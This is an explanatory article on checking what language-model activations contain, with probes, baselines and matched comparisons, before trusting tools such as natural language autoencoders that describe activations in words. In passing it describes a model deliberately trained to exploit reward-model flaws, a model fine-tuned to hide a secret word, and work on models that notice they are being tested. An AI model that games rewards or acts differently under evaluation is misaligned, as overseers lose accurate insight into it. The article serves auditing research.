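# Verifying internal representations in language models before building tools that verbalise them

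## What is being verified, and why do it before building the tool?

Large language models such as Claude, Gemma and Llama process text by computing with long lists of numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Since 2024, several groups have built tools that turn the numbers into English sentences, and developers now use one such tool when they audit a model before release. These sentences are fluent even when they are wrong. Verification means testing whether the numbers contain a piece of information, usually with much simpler methods, before anyone trusts or pays for a tool that puts it into words.

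### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this vector after a given layer at a given token position. It typically contains several thousand numbers, and a single number rarely means much on its own.

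The information in an activation depends on its position in the text and its layer. Each position draws on the positions before it, so the activation at the last word of a film review can hold information about the whole review. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) followed the final token of "Alexander the Great" up through a model's layers. Their readout pointed to Great Britain in the early layers, then to the Great Depression, and only later to Alexander.

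The standard instrument for testing what an activation holds is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. Suppose she wants to know whether a model's activations carry the sentiment of film reviews. She collects reviews with known labels, runs each through the model and saves the activation $h$ at the last token of one middle layer. She then fits a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

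$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

comes out high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. This is a linear probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its weaknesses.

To test the probe, she uses it to score reviews that it never saw in training. Suppose three positive reviews score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. There are nine ways to pair a positive review with a negative one, and the positive review scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive review scores above a randomly chosen negative one, which here is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Six reviews are far too few to support any conclusion about the probe.

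### Tools that answer in words

A probe returns a number for a property that somebody chose in advance. A verbaliser is a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words, so nobody has to choose the property first. The earliest examples needed no training. *Patchscopes*, from January 2024, copies an activation from one prompt into a placeholder in another, and the model's remaining layers turn it into words. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), from that March, does much the same, using a prompt to repeat or summarise the "message" at the placeholder.

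Trained verbalisers followed. In *LatentQA*, which first circulated in 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) fine-tuned a copy of the target model (the model under study) to answer open questions about its activations. In *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a verbaliser on broader data, which enabled it to answer questions quite unlike those it had trained on. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA pairs a verbaliser with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the verbaliser's text, and it doesn't need a question.

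NLAs went into use quickly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes them as common in pre-deployment audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

### Three claims inside one sentence

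A single line from a verbaliser usually contains more than one claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the following line break, the NLA's text suggests that the model already plans to end the next line on "rabbit". Accepting this means accepting that the activation carries information about "rabbit", that the model uses the information to choose its rhyme, and that the verbaliser reports it correctly. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

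A probe can provide evidence that an activation carries certain information, but a researcher has to intervene to show that the model uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the second model rebuild an activation from both the original and edited texts, then added the difference to the target model's activation at the line break. The steering worked roughly half the time, and the most common new rhymes were "mouse" and "house". To test whether the verbaliser reports correctly, a researcher has to check its text against something known. The same NLA output that was apparently right about the model's plan also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt.

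Researchers who work with probes have long known that a model can carry information without using it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it is causally used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a decodable property may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens' activations for others changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, the swap no longer changed the answer, even though probes read the count from those tokens with high accuracy.

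Even the claim that a model "carries" some information can be mistaken, because the probe may have found something else. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. Words tend to belong to particular categories, so the probe can score well by detecting which word is present. The researcher may then credit the model with a representation of grammar that the probe hasn't shown.

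Information can also be present and go unreported. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it, then trained activation oracles on those copies. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" became worse, not better, at finding "leaf". For models trained only on the cooperative version of the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Linear probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle. Probes also identified the secret word almost perfectly from the fine-tuned models' replies to unrelated requests, but Bersia and Gaintseva read that as a lasting trace of the fine-tuning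 and decline to conclude that the model was using the word.

The opposite failure is a report of something the activation doesn't contain, which can happen because language models fill in likely text. Chen and colleagues describe an activation that is verbalised as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may contain all of that, or it may contain only "Mount Everest", with the verbalising model supplying the rest as a likely continuation. They try to distinguish the two cases by measuring how much each word's probability drops when they remove the activation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raises a harder case in its summary of the activation oracle research. A target model may represent several facts about a user without combining them, and an oracle that receives the same facts may infer that the user is Irish. Even if the user is Irish, the report would be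 wrong about what the target model represents.

### The argument for testing first

A verbaliser generates text one token at a time from whatever vector it receives, so it produces an answer even when the vector holds nothing relevant. Karvonen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their oracles, which often answer when their confidence is low because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that four oracles named the secret word correctly on between 17% and 65% of samples, and that they gave auditors no reliable estimate of confidence with their answers. The wrong answers can be very specific. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about the memorability of a brand name.

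Better training may weaken this premise. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the claims they could check against the text became substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Researchers are still working towards a tool that produces no description when there is nothing to report.

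Wrong answers matter more when no one can look up the right ones. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates claims about the input text from claims about what the hidden state itself determines and claims about the whole process of computation, such as what the model plans or intends. Only claims about the input can be checked without already knowing what the model knows, and most of what overseers care about falls into the other two categories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this limit for their main application, detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested, and state that the model's true belief is unobservable. An NLA's training score can't replace the missing answer either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough to identify an activation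 and still misdescribe it.

The state is unobservable with a probe too. But a researcher who starts with a probe has to fix the labels and the comparison beforehand, and then gets a score that can come out at chance (0.5). A plausible paragraph from a verbalising tool comes with no score that would reveal a chance-level result.

An NLA also takes far more compute to train and run than a linear probe. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues 1.5 days on two nodes of eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, in addition to a supervised stage for both halves of the NLA. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens requires about five million tokens of description, and they consider a full reading impractical at around that length. A linear probe computes one weighted sum per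 activation and can be fitted on an ordinary computer.

The gap is sometimes narrower. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B in 10 H100-hours and one for Llama-3.3-70B in 90 hours on the newer H200, and a trained oracle can be used for any number of questions. If a trained NLA is already public for a model, the only expense is running it. Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training. A probe needs labelled examples for every property, and collecting them can cost more than the computing. Verifying first therefore saves the most for a team about to train an NLA on a new model, and little for a team that already has a working oracle but no labels.

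A team that skips the test risks building its tool on the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An NLA built on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced text about reward-model bias. NLAs built two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but never the underlying idea. The team had picked the earlier layer because previous interpretability work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Without that knowledge, they could have trained a complete NLA on a later layer and read thousands of fluent descriptions that never mentioned the bias.

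Testing first also makes later failures easier to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing trained twelve NLAs (four recipes, three random seeds each) and found that scores on two of their tasks barely moved after the first 100 training steps, whatever they changed. One task was to recover a blogger's age group from the activations on the blogger's posts. The researchers offer three possible reasons why information fails to appear in NLA text: the activations do not contain it, the training does not reward it, or the NLA has not yet learned to express it. For age, they suspect that the activations contain little information, partly because even the much stronger Opus 4.8 guesses age poorly from the posts themselves. That evidence is indirect, but a probe for age group on the same activations would test the suspicion directly and take a tiny fraction of the compute of one training run.

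### What a test cannot suggest

Testing first requires knowing what to test for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues observe that probing relies on classes defined in advance, so it doesn't help when nobody knows the categories yet. An activation oracle removes the need to train a new classifier for each property, but someone still has to think of the question, as Anthropic concedes in its summary. An NLA doesn't need a question, and the best argument for using one early comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

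Early training checkpoints of that model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA over a transcript in which a user mentioned vodka in English and got an answer in Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the NLA's text referred to Russian before the word occurred, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

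They then took five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively, and counted mentions of languages in the NLA text. In each, the NLA text persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed fixated, on very little evidence, on the idea that the user was "really" a speaker of that language. This suggested a fault in the training data, where prompts had been translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language. The team searched the data and found such examples.

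Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they could have reached this finding with a supervised tool, because they don't know what question they would have asked it. They add that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a prompted one. If an oracle is asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question already suggests the answer, and the oracle can say yes without using the activation.

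A single example doesn't show how often this works, but there is some systematic evidence. In the experiment with the reward-exploiting Haiku 3.5, an automated auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour without seeing the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time, against less than 3% for auditors without one, even when those had other interpretability tools. Most attempts with an NLA still failed, but the tool is worth having because it sometimes supplies the right idea when the alternatives almost never do.

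Some properties also cannot be tested with a probe. A linear probe may miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, which a verbaliser could in principle reach, so requiring a successful probe before building a verbaliser would sometimes mean missing a real signal. Sometimes the data needed to train a probe do not exist. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people and asked oracles for details such as a favourite food, given only the person's name. Often only three to five people shared a given answer, too few to train a probe on. The oracles got about 14% right on the open models, compared with roughly 5% for the same models without oracle training. The result is weak, but it is some evidence about a signal that a probe could not have been used to test.

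### Where a suggested hypothesis stands

The hypothesis still needs to be tested. The language-switching case is persuasive because of the work that followed the first reading, though some of that work is stronger evidence than the rest. The language counts come from the same NLA whose reliability is in question, but they do rule out the possibility that it inserts foreign languages into its text at random. The champagne substitution doesn't depend on the NLA, and it shows that the model did not need the word "vodka" to switch languages. The discovery in the training data is the strongest evidence because the hypothesis had predicted the peculiar kind of error found there. The research paper claims only that this discovery corroborated the hypothesis, while Anthropic's public account describes the data as the cause.

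Those checks don't test whether the activations carried "this user is a Russian speaker" at the tokens where the NLA mentioned Russian. A probe for the writer's native language could test this, and suitable labels are available. Bazzani and Mossing used a collection of English essays by writers with nine different native languages, and found that Qwen3-8B usually identified the writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The activations of Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than the model in the Russian example, therefore appear to carry some information about a writer's native language.

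The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the order of work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using an NLA as a convenient source of hypotheses, then validating them with other, possibly more resource-intensive methods. A team has good reason to test before it builds if it already knows which property it cares about and is deciding whether to train a verbaliser and on which layer. If it instead faces behaviour it cannot explain and already has a verbaliser, it may as well read the verbaliser's output first, but it then has to run its test on fresh material. The five transcripts in the Opus 4.6 case, for example, were chosen because the model had switched language in them, so they cannot show how often the NLA mentions Russian when the model goes on to answer in English.

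## Is the signal there at all, or would chance produce the same score?

A probe returns a score whether or not the activations contain relevant information. A score above chance can come from luck, uneven labels, the probe's capacity to memorise, or word identity that any network would pass along. To rule these out, researchers run baselines, in which they repeat the study with one component replaced by something known to lack the signal, then compare the scores.

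### From labels to a held-out score

The researcher from the film review example now collects 200 reviews, half positive and half negative. She first fixes the labels, including what counts as positive and who decides, so that she can't adjust them later to suit the result. As before, she saves one activation per review at a chosen layer and token position. She fits the probe on 100 reviews and scores it on the other 100.

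She needs to test the probe on the held-out reviews. If each activation contains 4,096 numbers, a common size, a linear probe has far more weights than training cases. It can almost always separate the 100 training reviews perfectly under any labels, even ones assigned by coin flip, so a perfect training score isn't evidence of a signal.

Holding out half of a small dataset wastes data, so a researcher can use cross-validation instead. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a preprint on detecting whether a model saw a benchmark during training, describes one way to do this. Braun divides the cases into folds and scores each fold with a probe fitted on the others. The probe is a ridge regression, which fits the weights by least squares while penalising large ones. Braun rescales the activations using statistics from the training folds only, and chooses the strength of the penalty using a further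 split inside those folds. These steps keep the test cases from influencing the fit, although a badly made split can still leak answers. Braun repeats the procedure five times with different fold assignments and reports the mean and spread of the scores.

### Constant guesses and shuffled labels

The simplest baseline is a constant guess. If 80% of the reviews in a dataset are positive, a "probe" that always answers "positive" has 80% accuracy and 80% precision, and many studies report these metrics. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because a constant score ties every pair of positive and negative reviews, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

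*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026) shows how much of a score a constant guess can explain. Its author posted this pilot study of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on an online forum and a web page. For each of six relations, the method learns a linear map from the activation for a subject, such as a person, to the activation for its object, such as that person's native language. Each proposed fact then passes a gate only if a large database of facts, with the relation in question hidden, contains independent evidence for it.

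For native language, the gate let through 55 proposals, all of them correct. When "French" was proposed for every person, the gate let through 63 guesses, and 56 of them (88.9%) were correct. The constant guess made only seven more errors than the original proposals, whose apparent success came mostly from French being a common answer in the data. Guessing "United States" for everyone's citizenship got 86 proposals through, 66.3% of them correct. With constant guesses as the comparison, none of the six relations met the standard set in advance.

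Shuffled labels test for luck. The researcher keeps the activations, deals the same labels out again at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the fitting. Averaged over many shuffles, the held-out score should sit at chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a leak, which according to Braun is usually in the rescaling or the folds. The spread of the shuffled scores also shows how far luck alone can carry a probe, and it gives a p-value:

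$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 200 shuffles, the minimum is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports this minimum for all five representations it tested, which means no shuffle matched the real score for any of them. The test therefore can't rank the five or show how far below 0.005 the true p-values lie.

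Refitting the probe after each shuffle matters because the fit is partly due to chance. In simulations with no signal, Braun compared this method with a common shortcut that keeps the fitted probe and resamples only the cases. Both tests had a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The shortcut gave false alarms in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, depending on the setting, while refitting gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%.

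Refitting thousands of times sounds expensive, but ridge regression has a convenient property. Its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels:

$$\hat{u} = \Pi\,\tilde{y}$$

The matrix $\Pi$ depends only on the activations and the folds, so the researcher computes it once, and each new shuffle $\tilde{y}$ requires a single multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression, the more usual choice for probes, has to be refitted for each shuffle.

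A low p-value means a probe's score is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show what the probe detects. If positive reviews happen to be longer, a probe that detects only length will easily beat a baseline trained on shuffled labels, because shuffling removes the labels' correlation with length as well as with sentiment.

### Control tasks

Memorisation is harder to rule out, because it can succeed on held-out text. A part-of-speech probe that only detects which word is present might learn to label "walk" a verb (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). It will then usually be right when "walk" appears in the test sentences too.

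Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a score a probe could earn this way. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept its tag wherever it appeared, in training and test sentences alike. The random tags follow no grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and recalling its tag. They then trained the same kind of probe on the real task and on this control task, and took the difference:

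$$\text{selectivity} = \text{task accuracy} - \text{control accuracy}$$

The probes were trained on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were therefore nearly equal in accuracy on the real task but far apart in selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

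Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read there. Choosing where to attach a verbaliser by probe accuracy alone could therefore lead to the wrong layer.

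Later writers use the term "control task" more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as random labels for inputs, and Braun uses it for labels drawn afresh for each case. Both amount to a shuffled-label test. Each case gets its own random label, so memorising the training labels doesn't help on held-out cases, and even a probe with enormous capacity scores at chance on them. Hewitt and Liang's version measures memorisation because a word keeps the same random label wherever it appears.

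A random-label control for whole texts needs something that recurs across them. With film reviews, a researcher could give each film a random label, apply it to all of that film's reviews, and test whether the probe can learn the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the differences between positions. All 50 main probes beat the within-position shuffles, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting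 more than position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build their control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but the control task gives it the same label every time. The task may therefore be a fairly trivial exercise that doesn't resemble language, and the best model for it is one that only memorises each word's label.

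*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, which conflicted with the paper's other tests. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task, so any success on that task must come from the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs more bits, and the researcher has less tuning to do.

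These objections limit what selectivity can show, but it is still useful for choosing between probes. The linear probe and the hidden-layer probe read the same ELMo activations, so the hidden-layer probe's low selectivity of 4.5 reflects the probe and isn't evidence that ELMo lacks grammar.

### A network that has learned nothing

Another baseline replaces the model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the same reviews through it and trains the same probe. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe may detect "dreadful" in its activations and get the sentiment right. If the probe scores as well on the random network as on the trained one, the label is readable from the activations, but the study gives no reason to think that training put it there. Braun uses a related baseline that takes less compute, the average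 of the model's token embeddings before any layer processes them.

The baseline produced a troubling result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active components at a time, picked from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these components features and hope that each matches one concept. A language model usually writes a short description of each feature based on the texts where it is active, which is close to what a verbaliser does.

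In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. To score a description, they showed Llama texts with certain tokens marked and asked it to use the description to judge which texts were marked correctly. For the largest model, the AUROC curves of the trained and random versions overlapped. Only a control that replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurred scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess models in which training made an obvious difference.

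The descriptions of the random networks' features were more or less right. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis lessons, medical simulators and running shoes. A feature that tracks a single word is easy to describe and score. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, and found that features became less tied to single words in later layers only in the trained model. They conclude that the usual scores don't measure how abstract a feature is, but they don't claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

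In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but froze parts of the SAE at random values, or limited how far training could move them from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used single features as probes, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

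The loosest of these baselines is only partly random. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so training can still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. Even so, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a tool has found anything the model learned.

### Searching for the best setting

So far the researcher has tested one layer and one token position. In practice she rarely knows in advance which to test, so she tries many combinations and reports the best score. Suppose she tries ten token positions in each of her model's 32 layers, for a total of 320 combinations. Suppose also that her test set has 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and that the activations contain no information about sentiment.

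At any one setting, her AUROC will average 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{50 + 50 + 1}{12 \times 50 \times 50}} \approx 0.058.$$

If there is no signal and the 320 scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will be, on average, about 2.9 standard errors above the mean, or 0.5 + 2.9 × 0.058 ≈ 0.67. If she had chosen a single setting beforehand, chance would have produced a score of 0.67 or better in only about one in 600 studies. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the score must exceed about 0.60 for a single setting chosen beforehand and about 0.71 for the best of 320.

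Real settings aren't independent. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers hold nearly the same activation and their scores rise and fall together. If the 320 settings behaved like 20 independent ones, the best score would average only about 0.61. Nobody knows the effective number of independent settings in advance, and a formula that assumes 320 could make her dismiss a real signal.

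A selection-aware null avoids the guess by repeating the search. The researcher shuffles the labels once, refits the probe at all 320 settings using that same shuffled list, and records the best score. She does this 999 times and compares her real best score with the 999 shuffled ones. Using the same list at every setting accounts for the correlation between settings, because a shuffle that suits layer 15 will usually suit layer 16 too, as a lucky set of real labels would. If 149 of the shuffled searches match or beat her real best score of 0.67, then p = (149 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.15, which is little evidence of a signal. If she had tested only one setting, the same score would have given p of about 0.002. She could instead choose the setting on one set of reviews and test only that setting on new ones, which avoids repeating the search but needs more data.

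*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applies this correction to the well-known claim that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. The paper studies similarity between models, not probes, but researchers in that area also search across layers, comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match. In simulations with pure noise, models with 128 layers got higher best scores than models with two. Correcting each layer pair separately didn't remove the inflation, but repeating the whole search on shuffled data did.

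In real pairs of image and language models, a language model's ability had a correlation of 0.86 with its overall similarity to image models, on a standard measure. Correcting for both the search and the width of the activations lowered that correlation to 0.45. The correlation for a measure of which items are near neighbours stayed at around 0.85, so part of the original claim held up.

Shuffling is valid only if the labels would be interchangeable in the absence of a signal. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped data need restricted shuffles. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which trains probes to detect pockets in proteins, shuffles labels only within each protein. Shuffling across proteins would also change the size of each protein's pocket, which would make the null differ from the real task and set the threshold too low. Because the paper makes a claim about the layer at which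 a signal first appears, its rule requires the score to beat its own layer's shuffled threshold at five consecutive stages. The study then applies this rule to the shuffled runs and counts how often it falsely detects a signal.

With very few cases, there are few ways to shuffle the labels, which limits how low the p-value can go. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps labels within matched pairs, and records a target as not testable unless the selection data and the evaluation data each contain at least eight distinct pairs. Four pairs, for example, allow only 16 arrangements of the labels, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.06.

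Whether a result is significant can depend on how much the null covers. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined 192 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Gemma 4 31B. Four heads whose removal mattered all ranked among the top 38 for copying text. A null for that single comparison gave p = 0.0013. When the null also covered the other scores and cut-offs the researchers might have picked, p rose to 0.0133, which is still fairly strong evidence. Braun's only significant result relied on a correction estimated from the data, which the original null treated as exact. Once Braun allowed for the correction's uncertainty, p rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the result was no longer significant.

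Two further findings in *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* disappeared in the same way. The author trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the Qwen model's activations and looked for features that picked out a class of things, such as humans, with at least 90% precision on held-out data. Forty-one features qualified, but so did 23 random directions. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 1,200 of 24,576 candidates by chance. The author then required each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, and none did. The revised test was also stricter in other ways, and the SAE had only about eight usable activations per feature. The author therefore attributes the result to a shortage of data and doesn't conclude that such features are absent.

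The other finding concerned single neurons that seemed to store programming idioms. All 13 target idioms passed a test against 500 random directions, but the search for these neurons had covered roughly 396,000 candidates. When the search over random directions was equally wide, the real neurons did between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as random directions. Like the neurons, random directions reached the top rank for 11 of the 13 idioms.

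A smaller effect survived when the author returned to the linear maps, excluded the very common answers and ran the maps over 62,000 subjects. This produced 696 facts that passed the gate, compared with 32 when using the wrong subject's activation and one when using a random direction. Outside sources covered only 107 of a sample of 400 facts, and 90.7% of those were correct. The covered facts concern the better-known subjects, so the accuracy for the obscure majority is unknown. The author calls the result partial by the standard set beforehand, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for a second model.

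## Do the compared conditions differ only in the property under test?

A probe that scores higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones has detected some difference between two sets of texts, but the sets may differ in several ways. For example, the positive film reviews in a dataset may also be longer than the negative ones and more often about comedies. Length and topic are then confounds: they vary with the label and could explain the score. A matched comparison removes them by using conditions that differ only in the property under test.

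### Length, topic and format

Length is the easiest confound to check for. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) used maths problems and short factual questions to compare a model's activations during reasoning with those during factual recall. The maths problems were usually much longer, and token count alone predicted the label very strongly. A probe trained on that data could have scored well by detecting length.

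A difference in topic between the conditions can mislead in the same way. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) cites other researchers' probe for strategic deception, which separated its test cases almost perfectly but sometimes fired on text that was merely about deception.

Prompt format is a serious confound in research on evaluation awareness, which asks whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a set of 400 prompts that several such studies use. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier using only which words each prompt contained, without access to any model, separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a real request. Length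 alone gave 0.595, so matching the prompts on length would have left most of the problem. A high probe score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model represents being tested.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from purpose by adding the two missing combinations. These were user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, used as a stand-in for tests in conversational form. The table gives the percentage of prompts that a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

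| Training data for the probe | Benchmark questions | Benchmark dialogue lines | User requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

Devbunova matched the usual two sets for length, but the output of the probe trained on them still depended on format. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the cue was the layout, not the formality.

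The success of the probe trained on all four sets is harder to interpret. Its held-out prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets. The dialogue lines are also doubtful examples of a test, because an opening line with no question attached looks like ordinary conversation. Devbunova describes the dialogue set as an approximation.

### Repairing a poor contrast

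Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations carry information about grammar, and first compares ordinary sentences with random text. A probe could easily separate the two, but random text also has unusual words, no topic and no familiar phrases.

She then scrambles the words of each ordinary sentence, so that "The dog sleeps on the mat" becomes "mat the on sleeps dog the". Both versions now have the same words and the same length. The scrambled one has also lost familiar sequences such as "on the", however, and a probe could detect their absence without any information about grammar. Her third attempt changes only the agreement between noun and verb:

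| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | The dog sleeps | The dog sleep |
| Plural noun | The dogs sleep | The dogs sleeps |

"Dog", "dogs", "sleep" and "sleeps" appear once in each column, so the probe can't get the answer from any single word. It needs information about how the noun and verb combine.

A language model usually still assigns a lower probability to the ungrammatical sentences than to the grammatical ones, so the probe may be detecting low probability instead of grammatical errors. The researcher can check this with sentences that are grammatical but unlikely, such as "The lamps sleep". If the probe marks them as ungrammatical, it is probably responding to low probability.

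### Building and scoring matched pairs

Most properties don't have such a table, so researchers write pairs by hand or generate them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs. Each pair presents one task twice, once as a user's request for help and once with an explicit reference to a benchmark or test. The two versions match in style, length and topic. The scoring data need to be matched just as carefully, but here they came from four datasets, one of real user conversations and three of benchmark questions. A probe built from well-matched pairs can still score highly on such data if its direction happens to pick up some of the difference in format between conversations and benchmark questions.

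A pair also allows a stricter comparison than two separate groups do. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the two members of pair $i$, the gap between their probe scores is

$$s_i^+ - s_i^- = w \cdot (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

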